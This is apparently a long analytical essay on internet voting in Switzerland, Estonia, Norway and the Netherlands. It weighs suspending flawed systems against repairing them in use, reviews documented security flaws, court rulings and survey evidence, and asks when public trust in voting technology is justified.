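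The Swiss Federal Chancellery lists six trial cantons, but only five took part on 29 November because Basel-Stadt was still suspended. In Neuchâtel, 19,115 people had registered, or 16.5 per cent of the canton's voters. About 51 per cent of them voted online, while overall turnout was 42 per cent. People who register are probably keener to vote anyway, so this doesn't show that internet voting raises turnout.

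Graubünden plans its largest expansion so far for February 2027, when residents of 48 of its 100 municipalities, about 66 per cent of the canton's voters, will be able to register. This share can exceed 30 per cent because people have to register. On 29 November, 10,595 people had done so, and 18.4 per cent of the canton's votes were cast electronically.

Swiss Post held another public intrusion test in the summer of 2026. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026), written by a company spokesman, reported that attackers had spent almost three weeks on the system without finding a critical vulnerability. Participation was much higher than in 2025. The company paid about 38,000 francs for six findings, one of which it rated as high-risk, according to *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (Swissinfo, 2026). The result is mildly reassuring about Swiss Post's servers, but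 it has no bearing on how a canton manages its passwords, which was the cause of the lost votes five months earlier.

In 2028, Swiss Post is due to hand part of the system's operation to Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecommunications company, as the journalist Fichter (2026) revealed in *Die Post lagert Teile von eVoting an Swisscom aus*. Fichter criticised Swiss Post's wider habit of moving its services into other companies' data centres. Swiss Post told Inside IT that Swisscom will process only public information, such as the date of a vote, the questions and the candidates. The components that protect secrecy and verifiability will stay in Swiss Post's own data centre.

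If Swiss Post keeps to this division, the move should not weaken the cryptographic checks. But it adds an organisation whose failure could interrupt a vote, and examiners will also have to check the new arrangement. It does not provide the second, independent set of software that the experts wanted in 2020.

### What the pause cost

By late 2020 the steering committee could already see some damage. The cantons were losing expertise as officials who had worked on internet voting for years moved to other tasks. Only a handful of cantons wanted to resume soon. Swiss Post was the only company or authority still investing in a system, although the federal government and the cantons had agreed in 2017 to aim for several systems.

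The pause did not cause all of this. The number of cantons offering internet voting had already fallen from fourteen in June 2015 to ten in February 2019, before the halt. Geneva had decided to abandon CHVote because of the cost, and the committee described a completely verifiable system as demanding and expensive to build. The higher security standard would probably have driven out small suppliers even if voting had continued. The loss of experienced staff is easier to attribute to the pause, since people with no online votes to run will find other work.

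Some of these setbacks have lasted. Three cantons resumed online voting in 2023, and five offered it at the end of November 2026, half as many as in early 2019. The Chancellery still lists a shortage of qualified independent experts among the five risks it watches most closely. The shortage matters a good deal because the system's security depends on outsiders finding its flaws.

Dependence on one supplier could also make the next pause harder to order. If someone finds another critical flaw in Swiss Post's system, every canton using it will have to stop at once, and a second long interruption might persuade the company to leave. The steering committee wrote in 2020 that the redesign depended heavily on Swiss Post's willingness to keep investing and that more cantons would have to take part. The authorities therefore have a reason to expand the trials that is unrelated to whether the evidence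 supports it.

The experts noted in 2020 that without internet voting, some voters abroad effectively lose their vote when post is slow, and more people vote by post, which has its own risks. But the pause kept a seriously flawed system out of use while Swiss Post rebuilt it. Most people in Switzerland could still vote by post or at the polling station, so the four-year pause affected them very little.

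### Ending the trials or extending them

In March 2026, Raoul Furlano, a member of Basel's parliament, asked the cantonal government to give up internet voting at least until it could guarantee absolute reliability. In his formal question, the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 23 (März 2026) betreffend gravierende Verletzung des zentralen demokratischen Grundrechts* (2026), he argued that the state must not accept any residual risk that puts the legitimacy of a vote in doubt. Postal voting has existed since 1995, and more than 90 per cent of votes are cast by post. Furlano suggested that the money for internet voting might do more good elsewhere.

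No voting method is absolutely reliable. The post also loses or delays ballots, so this standard would rule out postal voting as well as online voting. His argument about need is much stronger. When residents already have a simple method that nearly everyone uses, a new one gives them only some convenience and exposes them to risks that few of them can judge.

That argument does not work for someone whose ballot has to cross several borders. D'Souza, who protested outside Basel's city hall because her vote did not count, still called internet voting an important connection, since the post can be slow depending on where a voter lives. In a motion published by the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, other members of Basel's parliament asked the government to find solutions for voters abroad and people with disabilities, especially visual impairments, while the system was off. One idea was to let voters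 abroad send in their ballots with voting cards they had printed themselves, as Italy does.

Some voters abroad want to vote online, but demand is limited. About 1,850 of Lucerne's 7,072 eligible voters abroad, roughly a quarter, used the online system on 29 November, and about a fifth had done so in Basel in March. Some of the rest may have voted by post, and many probably did not vote at all.

The case for internet voting is therefore strongest for people who have no good alternative, and a trial confined to them would need to be only about as large as the one that restarted in 2023. But the cantons have expanded online voting mainly among residents. The number of residents who received online voting material grew about 26-fold between June 2023 and March 2026, while the number of voters abroad who received it hardly changed until Basel dropped out. Wider use may be the only way to keep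 a supplier interested, but it exposes a growing number of people who could easily have voted by post to the risk.

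## Estonia's decision to keep internet voting and repair it

Switzerland went four years without online voting while Swiss Post rebuilt its system. Estonia has offered online voting to every voter since the local elections of 2005 and has never suspended it, even when researchers urged it to stop or when hundreds of thousands of identity cards turned out to have a serious flaw. In the parliamentary election of March 2023, 312,181 people voted online, 51 per cent of those who voted.

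Defenders of this policy argue that a country can repair a voting system while using it, as long as voters have another way to vote and each repair makes cheating easier to detect.

### How an Estonian vote works

Estonians have a state identity card whose chip holds two secret keys, one for proving who they are online and one for signing documents. Some instead use a mobile version that stores the keys on a phone's SIM card. People use the same keys for banking, prescriptions and contracts, so Estonia did not have to build a separate way to identify voters.

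The final report on the 2023 election by ODIHR (2023), the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), describes the procedure:

1. In the six days before election day, the voter downloads the official program to a computer and identifies herself with her card or phone.
2. The program encrypts her choice and she signs the result, much like a postal vote in two envelopes.
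3. The program shows a square barcode containing the random number it used for the encryption. For 30 minutes she can scan the code with a phone, which fetches the stored vote and uses this number to display the candidate.
4. She can vote again as often as she likes, and only the last online vote counts. A paper vote cancels it. In 2023 officials removed 1,329 online votes for this reason.
5. After the polls close, officials delete the replaced votes, strip off the signatures, shuffle what remains and decrypt it on a computer with no network connection. An auditor then checks the shuffling and decryption.

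Repeat voting is meant to protect people who are pressured at home. The president challenged it in 2005, but the Supreme Court held that it was compatible with equal voting because it helps keep the vote free and secret. Since 2021, voters have been able to cancel an online vote on election day as well as during advance voting.

Jan Willemson works for Cybernetica, the company that developed the voting software. In *Recommendations to OSCE/ODIHR (on how to give better recommendations for Internet voting)*, Willemson (2025) argues that repeat voting makes online voting safer against coercion than a polling booth, where a hidden camera can record a vote that the voter can't change afterwards. This holds only for voters who can escape the pressure before the polls close, because a relative who stays with the voter until then can still dictate the vote.

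The first version of the system had neither the phone check nor a way for auditors to verify the count. *Estonian Voting Verification Mechanism Revisited* (Muş, Kiraz and colleagues, 2016) recounts that during the 2011 election a student wrote several programs that could block or change a vote on the voter's computer. Estonia added the phone check after that election and gave auditors a way to verify the count in 2017.

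### The 2014 security analysis

The best-known call for Estonia to stop internet voting came from a group led by J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. The group published its findings in *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Halderman, Hursti and colleagues, 2014) in May 2014, shortly before a European Parliament election. Members of the group had watched officials run the local elections of October 2013, interviewed officials and developers, read the published source code, worked out how the unpublished parts behaved, and built a copy of the system in a laboratory.

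The researchers saw staff in the election offices type passwords in view of a camera, download software over unprotected connections and prepare the voters' program on a poorly secured computer. They tested two main kinds of attack on a laboratory copy of the voting system. In one, malicious software on a voter's computer recorded the PIN codes, waited until the time for the phone check had passed, and cast a replacement vote the next time the voter inserted the card. In the other, altered software on the counting server changed the result.

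The group's *Executive Summary* (2014) blamed an obsolete threat model, meaning the designers had prepared for weaker attackers than a national election now faces. In the abstract of a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress that December, Halderman urged Estonia to give up the system before it suffered a major attack.

The electoral committee replied in May that the designers had already taken such attacks into account and that it saw no reason to cancel online voting. The European election went ahead as planned.

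The committee was right that a laboratory copy does not reproduce the monitoring and staff of a real election, but the researchers had watched the staff at work and found them careless. The committee also had no good answer to the attack on the counting server, because no outsider could verify the count. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), a survey of voting methods, still described the Estonian system as providing no evidence of a correct tally.

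That year Estonia introduced a new version, code-named IVXV, whose servers produce proofs that auditors can check with their own software. This largely addressed the attack on the counting server. The researchers had therefore been right about an important defect. Estonia repaired it without suspending internet voting, but held a European and a parliamentary election after they had published the defect and before it was fixed.

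According to *UC Modelling and Security Analysis of the Estonian IVXV Internet Voting System* (2021), nobody had yet carried out a systematic formal analysis of the new version, four years and several elections after its introduction.

### The identity card flaw of 2017

At the end of August 2017, a group of mainly Czech researchers told the Estonian authorities that the chips in the country's newer identity cards generated weak keys. The cards were a separate component of the voting system from IVXV, and the flaw affected about 750,000 of them in a country of 1.3 million people. The government announced the flaw on 5 September, a month before online voting opened for the local elections, which would be the first to use IVXV.

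Each card has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key, which never leaves the chip. The public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. The chip maker's software did not choose the primes freely. Each had the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and only k and a vary. This left far fewer primes to search. An attacker could work out the private key from the public one without touching the card, and then vote in the owner's name.

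The electoral committee let online voting go ahead, mainly because an attack on many voters would have been expensive. The researchers who found the flaw estimated that breaking one key of this length would cost up to about $40,000 in rented computing power, so 1,000 false votes might have cost as much as $40 million. Officials also closed the public directory of keys, although anyone who had received a digitally signed document from a cardholder already had that person's public key.

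The right-wing Conservative People's Party (EKRE), which has long opposed online voting, appealed to the Supreme Court. *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections*, from the public broadcaster ERR, reports that the court did not consider the risk great enough to stop the vote. The committee had to reassess the risk if new facts emerged, and to suspend online voting if it found that someone exploiting the flaw might significantly affect the results. If someone had already done so, it had to annul the online votes and hold a repeat vote.

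The cost argument for expecting few false votes is weaker for local elections than for national ones, because a few dozen votes can decide a seat in a small municipality. The court's safeguard also depended on someone noticing a false vote. A vote signed with a copied key would have looked genuine, and a citizen who had stayed at home would have had no reason to check whether someone had voted in her name.

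Online voting ran from 5 to 11 October, and election day was 15 October. The government did not suspend the affected cards' certificates, which link each key to its owner, until the night of 3 November. By then the researchers had published their method, and cardholders could renew their certificates over the internet or at a police office.

In September officials had no replacement to offer, and suspending the cards would have locked hundreds of thousands of people out of banks and public services. The order of events therefore doesn't prove that they put the election before security. But the committee could have refused online votes from the affected cards without suspending them for other uses. That would have caused much less disruption, because everyone could still have voted on paper.

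### Suspending one component

Such a partial stop would have been an alternative to both options being debated. Mobile identification did not have the flaw, so its users could have kept voting online while most cardholders voted on paper. Only voters whose keys were at risk would have lost the convenience of voting online.

Estonia could do this because the authorities knew which cards had the flaw, the rest of the system did not depend on those cards, and the people who used them had another way to vote. Switzerland could not do the same with its shuffling flaw, because every vote passed through the faulty step. An AI developer who disables one faulty tool and keeps the rest of a system running has to show that the fault lies in that tool and not in the model that uses it.

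Even when the conditions hold, suspending a component fixes only the known fault, while pausing the whole system gives examiners time to look for others. Estonia replaced the weak keys quickly and well, but that repair did not show whether IVXV, then in its first election, was sound.

### Twenty years of recommendations

ODIHR, which has no power over Estonian elections, has examined online voting at five parliamentary elections. Willemson counts 41 recommendations in its reports, some of them repeated. The table gives one prominent recommendation from each report.

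| Election | Recommendations | A prominent demand | Estonia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 9 | Stop recording the time of each vote | Kept the times, which show which vote is the last |
| 2011 | 13 | Let voters verify their votes | Phone check, from 2013 |
| 2015 | 8 | Make the count verifiable | Proofs for auditors, from 2017 |
| 2019 | 5 | Better protection against insiders | The developer disputed the example attack |
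| 2023 | 6 | Audit the removal of replaced votes; mend the phone check | Extra audit step in 2024; phone check unchanged by early 2025 |

This record is the best evidence for repairing a system while it is in use. Estonia met the most important demands, and each change made a particular kind of fraud harder. For example, the audit step added in 2024 closed a gap that could have let an insider choose which votes to delete as replaced.

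The repairs were slow, however. Estonia had used online voting for eight years before voters could check anything and for twelve before auditors could verify a count. The later improvements don't help establish whether the early results were right.

The flaw in the phone check is harder to fix. Olivier Pereira, one of the cryptographers who examined the Swiss system, described an altered voting program that sends the voter's real choice and then appears to crash. When the voter starts again, the program sends a vote for another candidate but displays the barcode of the first vote, so the phone shows the voter's real choice even though the other candidate gets the vote.

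The attack works because the phone does not show whether the vote it displays is the latest. The developers left this out deliberately, because someone who had forced a person to vote a certain way could otherwise demand to see the barcode and check whether the victim had voted again. Willemson asks ODIHR to say which protection it would rather weaken. That is a fair request, since a repair that stops this attack can make coercion easier.

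Willemson also argues that nobody could use the attack widely without being discovered. The attacker would have to get many people to install a false program, and each would see a crash. If one victim in a hundred reported it, the chance that 1,000 victims would all stay silent is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. ODIHR also thought the attack would be difficult to carry out on a large scale undetected, but still called the weakness a critical deficiency.

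The calculation shows that somebody would probably complain, but officials could still miss the fraud. Programs also crash when nobody has attacked them, and ten complaints among 300,000 voters might seem routine to a help desk. The defence works only if officials treat such reports as possible signs of an attack and can examine the affected computers.

### The 2023 election in court

In March 2023, early results from most polling stations put EKRE ahead with 24.9 per cent, against 20.3 for the governing Reform Party. Then the online votes arrived, more than three hours later than in 2019, and Reform won with 31.2 per cent to EKRE's 16.1. EKRE's leaders said the election had been stolen.

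ODIHR found no support for the claim. EKRE had spent years telling its supporters to distrust online voting, so few of them could be expected to vote that way. The delay also had an innocent cause. Officials now had to wait until the polls closed to remove the online votes of people who had also voted on paper, but they had not explained this beforehand.

Sixty-three people received the candidate lists for their former districts because the register was outdated. All but four voted again, and officials cancelled the votes of those four. The server also accepted an improperly formed vote that someone had submitted without using the official program, but officials discarded it at the count. Neither mistake came close to changing the result.

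The Estonian Human Rights Centre counts 17 complaints to the Supreme Court about the election. The court reviewed 12 of them, including eight about online voting. EKRE's complaints show how hard such cases are to bring. According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Estonia (2023), the party's chairman complained to the electoral committee within the three-day limit, but EKRE needed the signatures of three board members. The other two signed three days later, and the committee ruled that the party had missed the deadline. The court denied EKRE's complaints on 30 March.

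EKRE also wanted the servers' activity logs. Officials released some and withheld others for security reasons, but offered to repeat the processing and counting of the votes in front of auditors of EKRE's choice. The paperless Dutch and German machines had allowed no such check. But a recount would not have revealed a vote altered on a voter's own computer.

The court did criticise the law, ruling in 2019 and 2023 that parliament must itself regulate the important questions of online voting instead of leaving them to the electoral committee. Parliament amended the election act in May 2024. According to ODIHR's *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025), most of the changes moved the committee's existing rules into the act, often word for word. The governing majority passed the amendments without opposition support and rejected a proposal to suspend online voting.

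Critics have had less success getting courts to examine the system itself. The election observer Märt Põder complained that officials had published a false statement about the audit of the 2023 election. The Supreme Court of Estonia (2025) agreed that the committee could have corrected such a statement, but held that Põder had no right to demand it, because Estonian law lets people defend their own rights in election matters but not the public interest. ODIHR concluded that such rulings leave observers without an effective remedy. It also noted that observers may watch officials work but have no right to run the verification themselves.

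Estonia publishes the code of its servers and of the phone app for checking votes, but not the code of the program people use to vote. This is a serious weakness in a policy of repair. Switzerland learned of the worst flaws in its system from outsiders who had a legal right to read the code and publish what they found.

### Smartphones and the 2027 election

Estonia used online voting again in the October 2025 local elections. That year the election office and the state's information system authority also held a public trial of voting by smartphone, which the 2024 amendments had made possible. On 29 October 2026 the electoral committee decided to allow smartphone voting in the 2027 parliamentary election. InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Ingrid Kullerkann, as saying that most members thought the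 risks had been sufficiently reduced.

Põder and the association Ausad Valimised ("Fair Elections") challenged the decision, and this time they largely won. The Supreme Court annulled the decision on 27 November. Daily Baltic's *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia’s 2027 parliamentary elections* (2026) explains that voters would have had to download the program from Google's and Apple's app stores, on the companies' standard terms and outside Estonian law. The stores can alter the files they distribute, and the election auditor could have only partly checked the results.

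The court held that uncontrolled risks can damage confidence in an election even if they never materialise, and it did not ask for evidence that either company would tamper with a vote. It also held that the committee had failed to show that a small gain in turnout would outweigh those risks. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to extend online voting.

Voting by computer continues. Kesknädal's *Riigikohus tühistas otsuse mobiilhääletuse korraldamiseks. Lisatud Mihhail Kõlvarti kommentaar* (2026), in the newspaper of the opposition Centre Party, reports that the court stood by its earlier rulings on online voting in general and noted that a large share of voters use it. It is reasonable to treat computer voting differently from mobile voting, because voters can download the computer program directly from the state. But the number of users only indicates how much people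 would lose if online voting stopped, and doesn't measure how secure it is.

Mihhail Kõlvart, the Centre Party's leader, welcomed the ruling in the same article and argued that computers pose similar risks. He said that an expert had tried 17 attacks and that the auditors' program had detected only five. Kõlvart has a political interest in the matter, and he did not say which attacks the program missed or whether another safeguard would have stopped them. But if his figure is right, the audit that is supposed to justify continued use missed most of the attacks in that test.

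### Repair or pause

The strongest case for Estonia's policy is that a pause would have achieved little. Voters who distrust the online system can still vote on paper, and those who suspect their own computer can cancel an online vote at a polling station. Banks, doctors and ministries also use the identity system, so the state had strong reasons and a large staff to repair it in 2017. Regular elections let observers examine internet voting in use, and their reports led to improvements. A country that stops internet voting may lose the staff and the supplier it needs for repairs, as Switzerland partly did.

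Voters who avoid the online system protect their own ballots but not the result, which depends on everyone's votes. No attack has been proven in two decades. This is weak evidence that none occurred before 2017 but better evidence for the years since, because auditors can now verify the count, though they cannot see what happens on voters' computers.

EKRE proposes something close to a true moratorium, which would suspend online voting in parliamentary and European elections until the system has been proven in less important ones. Supporters of online voting reply that EKRE, the Centre Party and Isamaa, a conservative party that also has doubts, governed together from 2019 to 2021 and did not stop it. That record makes their present alarm less convincing, but it does not show that the technical objections are wrong.

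Estonia's choice to keep internet voting was easiest to defend in 2017, when officials could identify the faulty cards and estimate the cost of an attack, though they should have barred those cards from the vote. The case for a pause was strongest in 2014, when researchers had shown that the counting server could change the result without being detected. Pausing until the count was verifiable would have removed the online option from two elections, but people could have voted on paper in both.

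Estonian law lets the electoral committee suspend online voting and requires it to do so if it cannot ensure the system's security. But ODIHR found in 2025 that the law does not specify the criteria for that decision. If a serious flaw appears during the six days of online voting in 2027, the committee will have to decide on criteria while hundreds of thousands of people are voting.

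## Public trust and whether it is justified

Estonia's Supreme Court blocked smartphone voting partly to protect confidence in elections. But people can be confident in a system without good reason.

Reported trust is how much people say in surveys that they trust a voting system. Reliability is how well the system records votes, counts them and keeps them secret. Justified trust rests on evidence of reliability that people can assess themselves or through someone they have good reason to believe. The German constitutional court asked for justified trust when it wrote that trust in elections must be "well-founded".

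Surveys measure only reported trust. To judge whether that trust is justified, one can ask whether it would fall if the system became unreliable. If voters would trust a rigged machine as much as one that counts correctly, their trust is not evidence of the machine's reliability.

### Dutch voters and their voting computers

Statistics Netherlands' *Voters prefer computer to red pencil* (2007) reports, from the national voter survey, that nearly all Dutch voters trusted the voting computers at the November 2006 election. Campaigners had shown on television how to rig one about seven weeks earlier. Only 13 per cent of voters preferred the red pencil used for paper ballots and 31 per cent had no preference, which leaves about 56 per cent who preferred the computer.

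*Trust and distrust in electoral technologies* (Duenas-Cid, 2024) compares the Dutch election studies of 2006 and 2010. The share of voters with high trust in voting machines fell from 84 to 69 per cent. The country had gone back to paper by 2010, but 47 per cent still preferred the machines, while 24 per cent preferred paper. When asked which was more trustworthy, 27 per cent chose the machines and 22 per cent chose paper. Neither publication gives the sample size or the exact wording of the questions.

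The 84 per cent may already reflect a drop in trust after the broadcast, so a proper baseline would have to come from an earlier election. Even so, the figures fit poorly with the title of Loeber (2008), *E-Voting in the Netherlands*, which describes a move "from General Acceptance to General Doubt in Two Years". Officials and experts came to doubt the machines, but most voters never did. Duenas-Cid suggests that voters trusted the institutions behind the machines and lacked the expertise to follow the dispute.

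### Estonian trust by party and use

Estonian researchers have asked people about online voting since it began. Solvak (2019), in *Online Elections*, reports that on average nearly 70 per cent of people trusted it between 2005 and 2019, and that those who did were more likely to use it. This correlation does not show that using the system creates trust, because people who distrust it can vote on paper.

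Voters could not check their own votes for the first eight of those years, and auditors could not verify a count until 2017. Unless trust was far below the average in the early years, much of that trust came before the evidence that could have justified it.

Political loyalty explains some of this trust. In *Party Cues and Trust in Remote Internet Voting*, Ehin and Solvak (2021) argue that most people cannot judge such a complex system and therefore follow the parties they support. Using surveys of about 5,200 voters around 11 elections, they found that party attachment was an important influence on trust, and that differences in social background between the parties' voters did not explain this. Less educated voters were not especially likely to follow their party.

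Trust in online voting also correlates with attitudes and personality traits that have little to do with its security. *Trust in government or in technology?*, by Abdala, Plescia and colleagues, found a robust correlation between trust in the technology and trust in the government. *Internet voting* (2022) analysed surveys taken after the elections of 2011, 2015 and 2019, with 482, 535 and 546 respondents. In all three, people who scored higher on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes a tendency to think well of others, trusted online voting more. These findings don't show that the trust is mistaken, but people's personalities and the party they support don't depend on whether the software is secure.

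### Indirect evidence from Switzerland

The Swiss evidence does not allow a similar comparison before and after the 2019 halt or the Basel failure of March 2026. The closest measures concern digital government in general. In September 2025 voters approved a state electronic identity with only 50.4 per cent of the vote, and gfs.bern (2025), a polling institute, found that their choice mainly reflected political outlook and trust in institutions. A representative survey of residents aged 16 and over, gfs.bern's *Digitalisierung unter Druck* (2026), found that most were critical of digitalisation's effects on democracy. It was published in February 2026, a month before the votes were lost in Basel.

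After that failure, Swissinfo quoted the political scientist Lucas Leemann calling it a significant setback and Michael Hermann saying it would set online voting back by years. These were predictions, and later registrations in Neuchâtel and Graubünden show only that the failure did not put everyone off.

### The Norwegian trials of 2011 and 2013

Norway stopped internet voting while its users trusted it. Ten municipalities offered it in the 2011 local elections, and twelve did in the 2013 parliamentary election. *Internet voting trials* (2019), an overview by the responsible ministry, Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet, records that more than 250,000 people could vote online in 2013 and more than 70,000 did, about 36 per cent of those who voted there.

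People could vote online only during the advance voting period. After voting, they received a text message with a code, which they compared with their polling card to check that the vote had arrived unchanged. They could vote online again to replace an earlier vote, and a paper vote cancelled any online vote, even a later one.

In *Internettvalg*, an evaluation commissioned by the government, Segaard, Christensen and colleagues (2014) asked people to rate the most recent Norwegian election from 1 (conducted properly) to 5 (not conducted properly). The 2011 survey in the trial municipalities had 3,197 respondents, a response rate of 42 per cent. The table shows the share who gave a rating of 1, with the number who answered this question in brackets.

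| Group | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten original trial municipalities | 76% (3,123) | 81% (1,323) |
| Two municipalities added in 2013 | – | 81% (652) |
| Whole country | 86% (1,737) | 79% (1,704) |
| Internet voters in trial municipalities | 76% (866) | 84% (805) |
| Paper voters in trial municipalities | 77% (1,884) | 80% (1,045) |
| Non-voters in trial municipalities | 70% (374) | 70% (124) |

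Trust rose by five points in the original trial municipalities while it fell by seven nationally, which a supporter of internet voting could cite in its favor. Segaard and colleagues were more cautious. They thought the first trial had made people more alert to what could go wrong, and that trust rose because this alertness had worn off by 2013, when a search of press articles found 75 mentions of internet voting, down from 175. The national fall may be due to reports of an unsealed ballot box in Oslo, or to voters judging parliamentary elections more strictly than local ones.

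In 2013, 83 per cent of respondents in the trial municipalities also agreed that the technology was secure enough for people to rely on internet voting. The figure was 92 per cent among online voters and 77 per cent among paper voters. Some 94 per cent wanted internet voting to be possible in Norway, as did 71 per cent in the country as a whole.

Few voters can have known about a weakness found during Norway's 2013 election. According to VentureBeat's *Norway axes online voting experiment over security threats*, the security company Computas found that the encryption software generated random numbers from a predictable starting value, which makes encrypted votes easier to read. Segaard and colleagues are probably describing the same weakness when they mention technical problems with the encryption in the last week of advance voting. They note that the press and the public paid little attention.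 Trust among online voters was higher in 2013 than in 2011.

The organisers did try to let the public watch the count. *Trust in internet election* describes a public ceremony at the ministry on election day in 2013, where officials decrypted and counted the online votes. Spectators could see who was in the room and follow an explanation of each step, but they could not see the calculation, which was the problem the German court had identified in 2009.

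### Turnout, secrecy and the end of the trials

Internet voting did not raise turnout in Norway. Participation in the trial municipalities changed in line with the rest of the country. Among citizens abroad, turnout was nine percentage points higher for those registered in a trial municipality, but they had also received a polling card by post, which others abroad had not.

The findings on secrecy were mixed. The evaluation's English summary, ISF's *Internettvalg*, reports that 27 per cent of online voters said they had not been alone in the room and 7 per cent said somebody had seen how they voted. Very few people reported pressure to support a party, and online voters reported no more of it than others. This is reassuring, though someone under pressure at home may not admit it to an interviewer.

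Repeat voting protects only voters who know about it. Fewer than half of respondents knew that if someone voted both online and on paper in advance, the paper vote would count. Voters replaced 2,281 online votes with new online votes and 528 with paper votes, according to figures quoted in *Did Poor PR Kill Internet Voting in Norway?* (2014) on Internet Voting for All, a blog by an advocate of online voting.

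Norwegian law treats the secret ballot as a duty as well as a right, so a voter may not waive it. But many respondents found it acceptable for others to see a vote as long as nobody was buying it. Saglie and Segaard (2016), in *Governments should consider the consequences*, write that the state could deal with this mismatch either by adopting a less strict idea of secrecy or by doing without internet voting.

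The government chose to do without it on 25 June 2014. The Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *Internet voting pilot to be discontinued* (2014) gave three reasons: parties disagreed about the trials, the government wanted to protect voters' high confidence in elections, and voters knew too little about the safeguards. It saw "no broad political desire" to introduce internet voting. (VentureBeat's report drops the "no" and so reverses the meaning.)

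The BBC's *E-voting experiments end in Norway amid security fears* attributed the decision to voters' fears that their votes might become public. This explanation seems inconsistent with the surveys, and the ministry objected to it in a correction quoted by the same blog. The ministry said that 94 per cent of online voters trusted internet voting and that the trials had raised no significant security concerns. In saying this about security, it ignored the encryption weakness.

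Fears about secrecy did matter, but mainly among politicians. In 2013 most members of the responsible parliamentary committee wanted to stop the second trial, and the full parliament let it go ahead by only 50 votes to 47. Siri Dolven, who headed the ministry's election section, explains in *New voting technologies, voting procedures* that the objections mainly concerned the secret ballot and undue influence. Segaard says in Science Norway's *No more online voting in Norway* that secrecy was probably decisive. The disagreement was settled when the Conservatives and the Progress Party, which had tried to stop the trial, formed a government after the 2013 election.

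### Trust and reliability in four combinations

| | Sound system | Unsound system |
|---|---|---|
| **High reported trust** | Norwegian elections, held mostly on paper: 79% gave the best rating in 2013 | Dutch voting computers in 2006: 84% had high trust |
| **Low reported trust** | No clear case; the nearest is Estonian online voting since 2017, among supporters of the EKRE party | Swiss Post's version 2.1 in 2019, among the cryptographers who had read its code |

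The examples in the bottom row are weaker than those in the top row. The Swiss example shows the views of specialists, not the public. In Estonia, people still dispute whether the system is sound. This problem will often arise, because people who distrust a system rarely agree that it is sound.

It is unclear whether public trust in Norwegian internet voting was justified. ODIHR (2012) found that the ministry had ensured a high level of security in 2011, but wanted more formal procedures. If the 2013 weakness was serious, trust in the system that year was misplaced, as it was with the Dutch machines, and users' answers did not reflect the problem.

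### What a pause does to trust

A pause might restore trust by showing that the safeguards work. If an authority is known to stop bad systems, its approval of others is more credible. The Swiss Federal Chancellery rejected version 2.1 of the e-voting system in 2019 and allowed the rebuilt system into use in 2023, so voters had some reason to think that it would have refused again if necessary.

A pause might equally destroy trust by drawing attention to danger. Duenas-Cid argues that trust persists until someone shows it is misplaced, whereas distrust tends to reinforce itself and spread to related things. Voters who hear that the state has withdrawn its voting machines may start to doubt earlier results, or the officials who ran those elections.

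The Dutch figures are evidence against the more alarming version of this fear. More than two years after the withdrawal, 69 per cent still had high trust in the machines. Unless something else was raising trust, the withdrawal lowered it by at most 15 points, the total decline since 2006, and the campaign, the commissions and the court case must account for some of that. It is odd to count this decline as damage, because the machines did not deserve the trust they lost.

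There is little sign that the withdrawal restored trust in elections as a whole either, whereas the 15 points concern trust in the machines. Loeber finds in *Voter trust in the Netherlands* that Dutch trust in the electoral process, traditionally high, seems to be declining. Duenas-Cid believes the withdrawal helped protect confidence in elections, but he bases this on his 2021 interviews with people involved in the dispute.

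A scandal can cause both a pause and distrust, so the two will often appear together even if the pause has no effect on trust. To isolate the pause's effect, researchers would need to compare places that experienced the same scandal but responded differently. In the Netherlands in October 2006, Amsterdam and other municipalities lost the use of their Sdu machines while most kept their Nedap ones, and all had seen the same broadcast. In Switzerland in March 2026, Basel-Stadt suspended its trial while three cantons continued theirs. Neither comparison would be perfect, since the places that stopped also had the worse equipment or the actual failure.

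In 2017 Estonia publicised a serious flaw in its identity cards but did not pause online voting. A record share of voters in its 2019 parliamentary election voted online, which Solvak attributes to confidence. News of a danger need not destroy trust, at least when officials repair the fault quickly. Norway stopped online voting without a public scandal, so a survey soon after June 2014 could have measured the effect of stopping fairly cleanly. But in earlier surveys, national confidence fell by seven points before the government stopped anything. If that fall had come two years later, people could easily have blamed it on the decision to stop.

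### Distrust of a sound system

Public distrust can be a failing even in a voting system that counts correctly. An election has to settle who governs, and it does this badly if much of the losing side rejects the result. Where paper ballots work well, the state loses little by dropping the disputed electronic system. Norwegian minister Jan Tore Sanner reasoned similarly when he called political discord over the running of elections unfortunate.

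But Norway does not show that low trust is enough by itself, because voters' trust was high. The politicians' objection about secrecy would have applied even if every voter had been content.

Distrust alone should not be enough to stop a voting system, because a party can create it. EKRE spent years telling its supporters not to trust online voting, and Ehin and Solvak's findings suggest that voters listen to such messages. If low trust were enough, any party that expected to lose could try to stop a voting method its opponents' supporters use, including postal or paper voting, by campaigning against it.

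It seems fairer to ask what evidence the doubters would need. If they distrust a system because nobody can check it, they have found a defect, and the state should add a check or stop using the system. If a good check exists and they reject it without examining it, the state should give them an explanation and another way to vote, but it can keep the system for everyone else. EKRE's complaint falls between these two cases, because the repeat count that officials offered in 2023 could not settle doubts about voters' own computers.

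### Trust in an unsound system

Officials can have practical reasons to leave a trusted system alone despite a known weakness. Until someone exploits the weakness, the results are correct, and announcing it may help attackers and make voters doubt correct results. These reasons can justify a short delay while officials prepare a repair, as when researchers held back their method for breaking the Estonian identity cards.

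Public trust in voting machines cannot justify leaving a security weakness in place. Dutch voters trusted the machines because of their experience with them, but that experience would have been the same if an insider had been switching votes. An AI company makes the same mistake when it cites its number of users as proof that its system deserves trust.

High trust can also make a weakness last longer. The National Democratic Institute concluded that Dutch parties and others neglected the machines' security because they trusted the system and the election authorities so much. One of Duenas-Cid's interviewees said that people ask critical questions at first but "nod off" after ten years without trouble.

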